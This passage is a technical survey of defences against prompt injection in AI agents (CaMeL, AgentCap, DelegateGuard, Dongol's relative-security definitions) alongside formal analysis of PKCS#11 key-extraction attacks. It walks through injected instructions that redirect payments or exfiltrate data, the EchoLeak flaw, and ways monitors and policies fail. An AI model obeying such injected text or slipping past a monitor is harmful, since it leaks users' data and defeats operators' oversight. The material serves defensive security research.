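*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model plans the task as a short program that calls tools, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a separate quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer as a tagged variable, so hostile text in the email can't give the privileged model instructions. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to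 a Python policy, which allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an account statement to the address in a supplier's email, and an attacker has planted a different address there. The quarantined model may extract the attacker's address. The program still calls the tools the request requires, but passes one of them the wrong recipient. The address's tag shows that it came from the email, and the statement's tag shows who may read it, so a policy can compare the two and refuse the call. If the operator hasn't written such a policy, the statement goes to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* acknowledges that an injection can still change a variable's value, and relies on the tags and policies to deal with it.

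CaMeL is harder to use because it plans before reading tool replies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which tested it with several agents working together, had to add the exact reply format to every tool description, because the privileged model writes the code that processes a tool's reply before it has seen one. An ordinary agent can work out the format when the reply arrives. The paper considers adding the formats a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. CaMeL was also much slower than simple filters and prompt-based defences in *ToolFence*'s tests, because it may have to rewrite a faulty program and make extra model calls to process untrusted text.

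### AgentCap: tokens for single actions

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use signed tokens, which are closer to capabilities in Hardy's sense. AgentCap connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol. For each call, the agent states a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A policy engine then issues a token only if the call meets all seven of these conditions, which it checks in order:

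1. AgentCap hasn't cut the agent off for earlier misbehaviour.
2. The tool is in the operator's catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments have an acceptable origin.
4. The policy allows the tool for the stated purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent has valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.

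The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. In the example policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and can be used once, and the agent must first have permission to check the balance.

The check on the origin of arguments stops misdirected payments. The policy marks the recipient as sensitive, and AgentCap tracks which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which came from untrusted text. AgentCap refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, but can allow it if the user also named that recipient.

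An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session, but only with limits at least as strict as its own. If a parent token covers action a and resource r, allows b calls, expires at time e and permits d further delegations, the child's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

This rule compares each child only with its parent, so a parent with a budget of three calls could give two children three calls each. If the budget is meant to limit the total, the gateway must also count their calls together.

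Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks, with 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
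| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

These are large reductions with modest drawbacks, but each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks weren't tailored to AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao trace the remaining successes to three causes. Some attacks only needed the agent to write something in its reply, which AgentCap doesn't check. Others changed an argument the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or arrived through a field it hadn't marked as untrusted.

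The trust score could cause trouble in ordinary use. It starts at 0.8 and loses 30% after every refusal, while each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap to 1. The bank's payment rule requires at least 0.8. A single refused call would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent couldn't make another payment until it had 79 normal outcomes.

### DelegateGuard: authority for a purpose

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers agents that hand work to other agents. In its example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent gives the formatting to a worker agent. A hostile clause in the contract instructs the worker to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address.

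DelegateGuard gives the worker a capability that specifies its holder and purpose, the labels of the data the worker may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. The capability also limits how many more times the worker's authority can be delegated. Each delegation can remove labels, operations or destinations but never add any. The worker in the example may handle confidential clauses, transform them, and transmit them only to the user. When it tries to send the covenants to the outside address, DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because that destination isn't in the capability.

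If the user cancels the task, DelegateGuard revokes the main agent's capability and every capability derived from it. This matters because a worker may start a queued job after the user has cancelled the task that created it.

The basic tests paired 45 attacks with 45 harmless requests, and DelegateGuard decided all of them correctly. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any correct implementation would do so, since each attack asked for something outside the capability. In more informative tests, the attacks tried to misuse authority that the worker did have. DelegateGuard let through three of these 26 attacks, and so did a simple list of permitted destinations. But DelegateGuard stopped ten actions that the list allowed. Five came from workers whose tasks the user had already cancelled, and five would have sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

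In longer trials with the model Qwen2.5-7B, 38 of 45 attacked tasks leaked data without protection, and nine did so with DelegateGuard. All nine came from a code-review task that required the worker to post comments outsiders could read. The worker was also allowed to handle details of an unpublished vulnerability, so an attacker could get it to put those details in a comment.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any monitor that ignores the content and amount of the data, whenever outsiders can see a permitted destination. If the monitor allows a harmless message to that destination, it must also allow a secret one with the same sender, purpose, labels and operation, because it can't tell them apart. An observer can then read the secret.

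The proof assumes that the secret message has the same labels as the harmless one. DelegateGuard could refuse vulnerability details while allowing ordinary comments if trusted software labelled all data correctly and the policy kept the two separate. But in the code-review task, the policy let the worker send data with the vulnerability label to the public comments, so better labels alone wouldn't have helped. Some attacks also assumed that workers could declare their own labels. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining capabilities with content checks and explicit rules for releasing information.

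### Who writes the policies?

All three designs depend on policies that somebody has to write. *CapLite* (2026), which compares CaMeL with other defences, used the policies that CaMeL's designers had written for each part of the benchmark. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote policies for each area of AgentDojo, using the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. They finished before running the tests, which is good practice, but a business can't expect to have a complete list of the tasks its staff will request.

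A small mistake in a policy can undo most of the protection or block harmless requests. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to DelegateGuard's initial permissions, as an operator might do for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they left out permission to transmit data, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 harmless requests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a similar fault in one of their own policies, where two conflicting rules prevented any agent from getting permission to delete a customer's record.

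Having a model write the policy saves this work but can make the agent less useful. Progent, another defence, generates its policies from the user's request. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but the agent completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% with AgentCap. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls for including an argument the model hadn't expected.

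Handwritten policies also reduce usefulness. With no attack under way, AgentCap lowered the AgentDojo task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. A company might accept this loss for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for one that only looks up opening hours.

### Services that accept only broad keys

At Tymshare, the operating system could have enforced capabilities, but an agent's operator usually has no such control over outside services. AgentCap's tokens work only with its gateway, and CapSeal's session handles work only with its broker. If the accounting service accepts only a key that opens every invoice, the gateway still has to use that key, however narrow the agent's capability is. The Model Context Protocol doesn't solve this either because, according to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, it has no standard way to limit a call's purpose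 or the origin of its arguments.

The gateway's code therefore has to do all the narrowing, and the accounting service won't catch its mistakes. If the service offers a separate key for each supplier, the operator can at least limit the effects of a mistake to one supplier's invoices.

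## How a gateway can be checked before it is trusted

If the services behind a gateway won't catch its mistakes, the operator needs to find them before connecting an agent. Researchers have searched for such mistakes in security modules since the early 1990s and can now prove that some configurations have none. Two papers from November 2026 apply related proofs to AI agents. All of this work depends on an exact description of what each command or tool does.

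### Computing what a caller can reach

To compute the closure, which is everything a caller could ever obtain, an analyst lists the caller's starting values, writes each command as a rule and specifies the forbidden results. If S₀ is the starting set, a program repeatedly computes

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ together with everything one permitted call can produce from Sₙ.

The interface is unsafe if any of these sets contains a forbidden result.

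Four commands from PKCS#11, the standard for cryptographic devices, show how this works. The caller refers to keys inside the device by their handles. The notation {x}y means x encrypted under y.

| Command | What the caller needs | What the caller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap | Handles for keys x and y, where y may wrap | {x}y |
| Decrypt | {x}y and a handle for y, where y may decrypt | x |
| Encrypt | A known value x and a handle for y, where y may encrypt | {x}y |
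| Unwrap | {x}y and a handle for y, where y may unwrap | A new handle for x |

The caller can also compute things outside the device. In particular, anyone who has {x}y and knows y can work out x.

Suppose the device holds a secret key T, which the caller must never learn, and a key W that may be used both to wrap and to decrypt. The caller has handles for both. In the first round, the program wraps T under W and adds {T}W. In the second, it decrypts {T}W under W and adds T, which is the forbidden result. This is the conflict between key roles that Clulow described.

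The roles can be separated so that W may only wrap and a different key, D, encrypts and decrypts data. If we leave out the unwrap command for now, the caller can still get {T}W, so the bank can still store a copy of T elsewhere, but the caller can't remove the encryption because W no longer decrypts. The program can't confirm this by listing every reachable value, because the caller can encrypt {T}W under D, then encrypt the result, and so on forever. Instead, the analyst can show that T and W never appear outside the device except encrypted under W. This is true at the start, and wrapping, encrypting and decrypting all keep it true, so no number of calls will reveal T.

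This argument fails once the device can also import keys. *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!* (Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues) describes a device on which no key can ever both wrap and decrypt, but one key can both encrypt and unwrap. The caller makes up a key, has the device encrypt it as data, and then has the device unwrap the result, so the device now holds a key whose value the caller knows. The caller marks this key as a wrapping key, wraps T under it and decrypts the result outside the device. This longer attack still works after the repair that blocked the two-call attack.

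A model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, found the longer attack. In *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*, Delaune, Kremer and Steel had to extend the basic method, which assumes that a caller never loses an option. PKCS#11 lets callers set and unset many key attributes, so one call can rule out another. Their model therefore tracks the device's settings as well as the caller's knowledge. After blocking one attack, an analyst has to run the search again, because the remaining rules may allow another.

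### Seventeen security tokens

A search of the standard's rules is only useful for devices that follow them. Researchers in Venice and France built a program called Tookan to examine real products. According to secgroup, the Venice research group, Tookan works out which functions a device supports, builds a model of the device and runs a model checker on that model. If the model checker finds an attack, Tookan tests it on the device.

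*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Focardi, 2010) reports tests of 17 commercial security tokens, small devices such as smartcards and USB sticks that store keys. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions. According to secgroup, every token that let callers wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable, and the others avoided attack by omitting that function.

With these products, a buyer could therefore have safe keys or a way to export them, but not both. This matters a lot to a bank that has to share keys between devices, though it may not matter to someone who uses a token only to sign documents. A gateway operator faces much the same choice when a tool is dangerous in combination with others. Removing the tool is the simplest fix, and often the best one if the agent rarely needs it.

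The same researchers designed a secure configuration that required no new cryptographic mechanisms, added it to a software simulator and checked it with Tookan. The results therefore don't show that safety always requires giving up a function. Manufacturers had probably given up more than necessary, although they had no earlier published configuration of this kind to copy.

Tookan also found faults that no analysis of the standard could have revealed. secgroup later published a longer list of 20 devices and programs, 12 of them vulnerable. In seven of the 12, the first fault Tookan found was that the device returned a key the standard forbids it to reveal. These devices weren't oracles, since they broke the standard's rules, and a proof that those rules were safe would not have protected the keys.

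### A cloud HSM configuration with a proof

Focardi and Luccio wanted to protect sensitive keys without removing any commands. In their 2021 configuration, key managers create wrapping keys and a security officer marks them as trusted. The configuration has five rules, each of which blocks a known way of extracting a key.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Sensitive keys leave the device only under a trusted key, or not at all | An application wrapping them under a key it controls |
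| The security officer trusts only keys that key managers created for wrapping | An unsuitable key becoming trusted |
| These keys only ever wrap and unwrap | Wrapping a sensitive key and then decrypting the result |
| These keys can't leave the device, even encrypted | Importing a copy with a different role |
| The device generates these keys itself | Importing a wrapping key that the caller already knows |

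The rules remove no commands, but they do limit how a company can manage its keys. Because a trusted key can't be wrapped, a company can't build a hierarchy in which higher-level keys protect lower-level wrapping keys. It has to copy trusted keys between devices by some method outside the standard, such as the synchronisation that cloud providers offer.

Focardi and Luccio assumed that an attacker controls the ordinary users and can send any command those users can. They used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to prove that this attacker never learns a sensitive key, however many users, keys and sessions there are. Tamarin checked the whole model in about a minute and a half on a 2018 laptop.

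To keep the proof manageable, the model gives the attacker more power than a real one would have. For example, if a key may encrypt or decrypt data, the attacker in the model can use it freely outside the device. This simplification is safe because a configuration that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands a weaker one. Tamarin also confirmed that each modelled action could happen. Otherwise, a mistake that prevented every action would have made the secrecy proof succeed simply because nothing could happen.

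The proof assumes that the security officer and the key managers follow the rules and that attackers do not take over their accounts. It also assumes that only a key's owner may change its attributes, a restriction that Amazon's cloud HSM documentation describes for shared keys. The model covers encryption with shared secret keys and the most important attributes, but not the whole standard. The device must also implement the commands correctly, which many tokens in the Tookan tests did not.

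Even when all these assumptions hold, the proof shows only that keys cannot be extracted. An attacker who takes over an application can still use its keys to decrypt messages or sign documents. Focardi and Luccio give the example of an authority that issues certificates for websites. An intruder with temporary access could issue false certificates, which the authority could later revoke. If the intruder copied the main signing key, the authority would have to revoke that key, which would invalidate every certificate signed with it. Preventing extraction is therefore valuable, but an agent's operator usually also needs to know what the agent can do with a key it cannot extract.

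### A reference agent in place of a policy

An agent that handles other people's emails has to let those emails influence its actions, and its replies may have to disclose some of the user's data. Noninterference is therefore too strict for many useful agents, as it was for the PIN check. A policy that lists every permitted disclosure would have to change with every task.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent. The method applies to agents that make a fixed plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model reads untrusted content only as data and never obeys instructions in it. The real agent's model may obey such instructions, and the attacker chooses which ones it obeys and when.

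For a run r of the agent, let Sec(r) be the secrets, In(r) the attacker's content and Obs(r) what the attacker observes. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak if In(r₁) = In(r₂) but Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂), because what the attacker sees then depends on something other than the attacker's own content. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair, the reference agent has runs v₁ and v₂ that start with the same stored data and satisfy

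Sec(v₁) = Sec(r₁), Sec(v₂) = Sec(r₂), In(v₁) = In(v₂), Obs(v₁) ≠ Obs(v₂).

This means that if prompt injection lets an attacker tell two possible secrets apart, the attacker could also have told them apart by sending the reference agent some ordinary content, possibly different from the injected text. Suppose an assistant's task is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar leaks nothing new, since a genuine request would have got it too. An injected instruction to send a password-reset code does create a new leak, because the reference agent never sends the code.

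This definition concerns secrets, and an injection can also cause harm without revealing any. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) therefore adds a definition for actions, called relative integrity. Let T(r) be the trusted inputs in a run, and Log(r) the trusted inputs and the agent's actions in the order they occurred. If T(r₁) = T(r₂) but Log(r₁) ≠ Log(r₂), something other than the trusted inputs changed the agent's behaviour. The reference agent must then have runs v₁ and v₂, from matching starting points, with

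Log(v₁) = Log(r₁) and Log(v₂) = Log(r₂).

Dongol illustrates this with an agent that a user has asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent obeys an instruction in the invoice to make a second payment, to Mallory, relative integrity fails because the reference agent pays only once. It also fails if the agent obeys an instruction to delete Bob's email. But relative integrity holds if the agent obeys an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, because the reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice named Mallory as the payee.

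That last verdict correctly places the problem in the plan, under which the agent pays whatever payee the invoice names. Making the model ignore instructions wouldn't stop it from paying a fraudulent invoice. The operator has to change the plan, for example by allowing payments only to known suppliers. If the agent has relative integrity, the operator can check this rule on the reference agent. If the rule holds there, it also holds in every run of the real agent in which untrusted content can change what happens.

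An agent can meet both definitions and still be unsafe, because the two definitions may rely on different runs of the reference agent. Dongol describes a support desk where the model decides whether a customer's email contains the right credential. An attacker gets the model to accept an email that doesn't. Relative security holds because the reference agent also reveals whether a guessed credential is right. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer with the right credential would get the same reply. But the attacker's email works for two different credentials, which no single email to the reference agent would do.

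A stronger condition, relative robustness, rules this out. It requires relative integrity, and the same pair of reference runs must reproduce both the leak and the actions. Like robust declassification, it limits an attacker's influence over what a system releases, but it uses the reference agent in place of a designer's list of endorsed inputs. The support desk meets the condition if ordinary code, rather than the model, compares the credentials.

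### EchoLeak and common defences

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's email and documents. An outsider's email could make Copilot disclose the user's data. In Dongol's model, relative security fails because the same email leads Copilot to send different requests depending on the user's data, while the reference agent's request depends only on the email. Relative integrity holds because some other email could have led the reference agent to make the same request. Relative robustness fails, as it always does when relative security fails.

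A reviewer who looked only for actions outside the agent's task would have missed this flaw, because the data left through a type of request the agent makes anyway. The result also depends on the task. If the plan called for an answer in plain text only, the reference agent would never make such a request, and relative integrity would fail too.

The model is much simpler than the product. It has one piece of user data and one email, and it leaves out Copilot's search through many documents and the filters that the attack evaded. Microsoft has since patched the flaw, and Dongol leaves analyzing the patched version to future work. In the model, all three properties are restored if the agent loses the ability to make these requests as soon as it reads untrusted content, but this also blocks the requests needed to handle legitimate emails.

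Dongol judged common defences in the same way, using a small example agent for each.

| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw risky tools before reading untrusted text | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Withdraw them after reading it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Allow only listed arguments | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Have a separate model without tools read the text, with no tags on its answers | Fails | Holds | Fails |
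| Ask the user to approve a tool | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ask the user to approve the exact call | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Some of these verdicts cover only the attacks in the examples. With the list of arguments, for instance, the monitor blocked one of the two injected calls that Dongol modelled and allowed the other, which carried no secret. Other injected instructions could still leak information through the presence or absence of a call. Approving the exact call is safe only if the attacker can't observe timing and the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions.

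Dongol proves more generally that withdrawing tools in time gives relative security for every plan if the monitor withdraws all the tools that injected text could make the agent call and never restores them. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies. It allows the attacker to see the content and order of messages, but not their timing.

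This protection can prevent useful work. An agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't do so if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that refuses every call therefore passes trivially, and the eight restricted security tokens were safe for a similar reason. An operator has to measure separately whether the agent can still do its job.

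Relative security also doesn't limit how much an attacker learns. Suppose the reference agent answers yes or no to one guess at a secret, and an injection makes the real agent send the entire secret. Dongol points out that the definition accepts this because, for any two secrets, the attacker could have told them apart by guessing one, even though each answer reveals only one bit. For the PIN check, the definition would treat one answer and the whole PIN as equivalent. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects the example by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without regard to the secret.

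For gateways, the most important limitation is that the comparison measures only what injection adds. If an obedient agent could already use the gateway as an oracle, the reference agent can too, and the definition doesn't count the leak. The operator still has to analyse the gateway itself. Dongol's results help in one respect, because if no one dealing with the reference agent can tell certain secrets apart, no one dealing with a relatively secure agent can either. The operator can therefore study disclosure through the plan without considering every possible injection.

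### What carries over to agent gateways

Writing down starting values, rules and forbidden results is useful for any gateway, and sometimes it leads to a simple proof. Suppose the agent that answers suppliers' questions must never show one supplier another's invoice, and its lookup tool takes the supplier's identity from the login. If the agent starts each session with no data from other sessions, the only invoices it can read are those of the logged-in supplier. Its reply therefore can't disclose another supplier's invoice, however the model behaves. The proof fails if the agent has a memory that it shares between suppliers.

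Free text is much harder to check when an agent has read something it mustn't pass on. A PKCS#11 command returns a value with a known structure, whereas a text argument can contain anything the agent has read, reworded or encoded. To be safe, an analyst has to assume that every text argument may contain all of it. An agent that can both read confidential files and post public comments then always fails the check, even if it would never post anything confidential. Miller and Shapiro found this kind of worst-case answer too coarse to be useful. An operator can get a better one by replacing the text with fields that accept only a few values, although each field still carries some information.

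Adding a tool at run time can invalidate an earlier result. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent is relatively secure if it has only an inbox or only a tool for fetching web pages, but it leaks data if it has both. Removing a tool can also change the result, because the reference agent may lose its own way of disclosing the same information. A gateway should therefore offer only the tools that the analyst checked, and the operator should repeat the analysis before adding another. The computation may take only minutes, as it did for the HSM configuration, but writing an accurate rule for the new tool is likely to take longer.

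It may be impossible to write that rule for a tool that depends on an outside service. The service's documentation describes what it should do, but the token tests show how far a product can depart from its specification. An online service can also change overnight, whereas each device Tookan examined stayed the same. If an analyst doesn't know what a service does, the safe assumption is that it may do anything its credentials allow. This gives operators another reason to ask for keys with few permissions.

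Dongol's model also excludes tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. It excludes agents that choose each call as they go, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The invoice agent and many others work this way, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. An operator could redesign some of these agents to plan first, but would have to accept the inconvenience that CaMeL's users encountered.

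An analysis also covers only effects that somebody has described. In the HSM proof, the forbidden result is the loss of a key, so the proof doesn't address misuse of signatures. Dongol's main definition doesn't compare runs in which different numbers of messages reach the attacker, so it can miss information that the number reveals. In the earlier example of a 2,000-dollar bill paid in four instalments, checking a rule about individual payments will never reveal a problem. Once the operator forbids paying a supplier more than 500 dollars in total without consent, an analyst can find the sequence immediately.

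### What proofs and tests support

Adversarial testing avoids many of these modelling problems because testers attack the system itself, but its results are harder to generalise. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%, but only for attempts like the ones in the test. Real attackers study a defence and look for attempts that work. ScopeGate's perfect scores in its author's own tests have this limitation.

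Dongol cites research in which attackers got past twelve existing defences by adapting their methods to each one. Most of these defences had previously been reported to stop nearly all attacks. A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark therefore gives little assurance against someone who keeps trying.

A proof covers every sequence of calls in the model, including those that nobody has thought of, while even a very large test tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. But a proof can't detect a tool that works differently from its rule or a forbidden result that the analyst forgot.

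| Check | What a clean result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search up to a fixed number of calls or keys | The model has no attack within those limits | Longer attacks, errors in the model |
| Proof for any number of calls | The model never reaches the forbidden result if the assumptions hold | Errors in the model, broken assumptions, effects the policy omits |
| Adversarial test | The testers' attempts failed on the system they tested | Attempts they didn't make, later changes to the system |

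Proofs may be getting easier to write. Dongol's first paper comes with about 31,600 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Anthropic's Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof. People still had to confirm that the formal definitions matched the ones in the paper. For a gateway, they would also have to confirm that the model matches the tools and that the policy matches what the operator wants. Those tasks are likely to remain difficult even if proofs become easy to write.

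Proofs and tests are more useful together. Tookan used a model to find promising attacks and then tried them on the device, so an error in the model couldn't produce a false alarm. When Dongol shows that an agent leaks, the result includes two secrets, the attacker's input, and the observation that distinguishes the secrets. Developers can turn these into a test and rerun it after every change.

Testers can also focus on a proof's assumptions. For the HSM configuration, they can log in as an ordinary user and try to change a key manager's key. For a monitor that withdraws tools, they can check that the tools stop working before the agent sees any untrusted text. They should also look for ways to act without going through the monitor, as agents did in Kodathala's tests.
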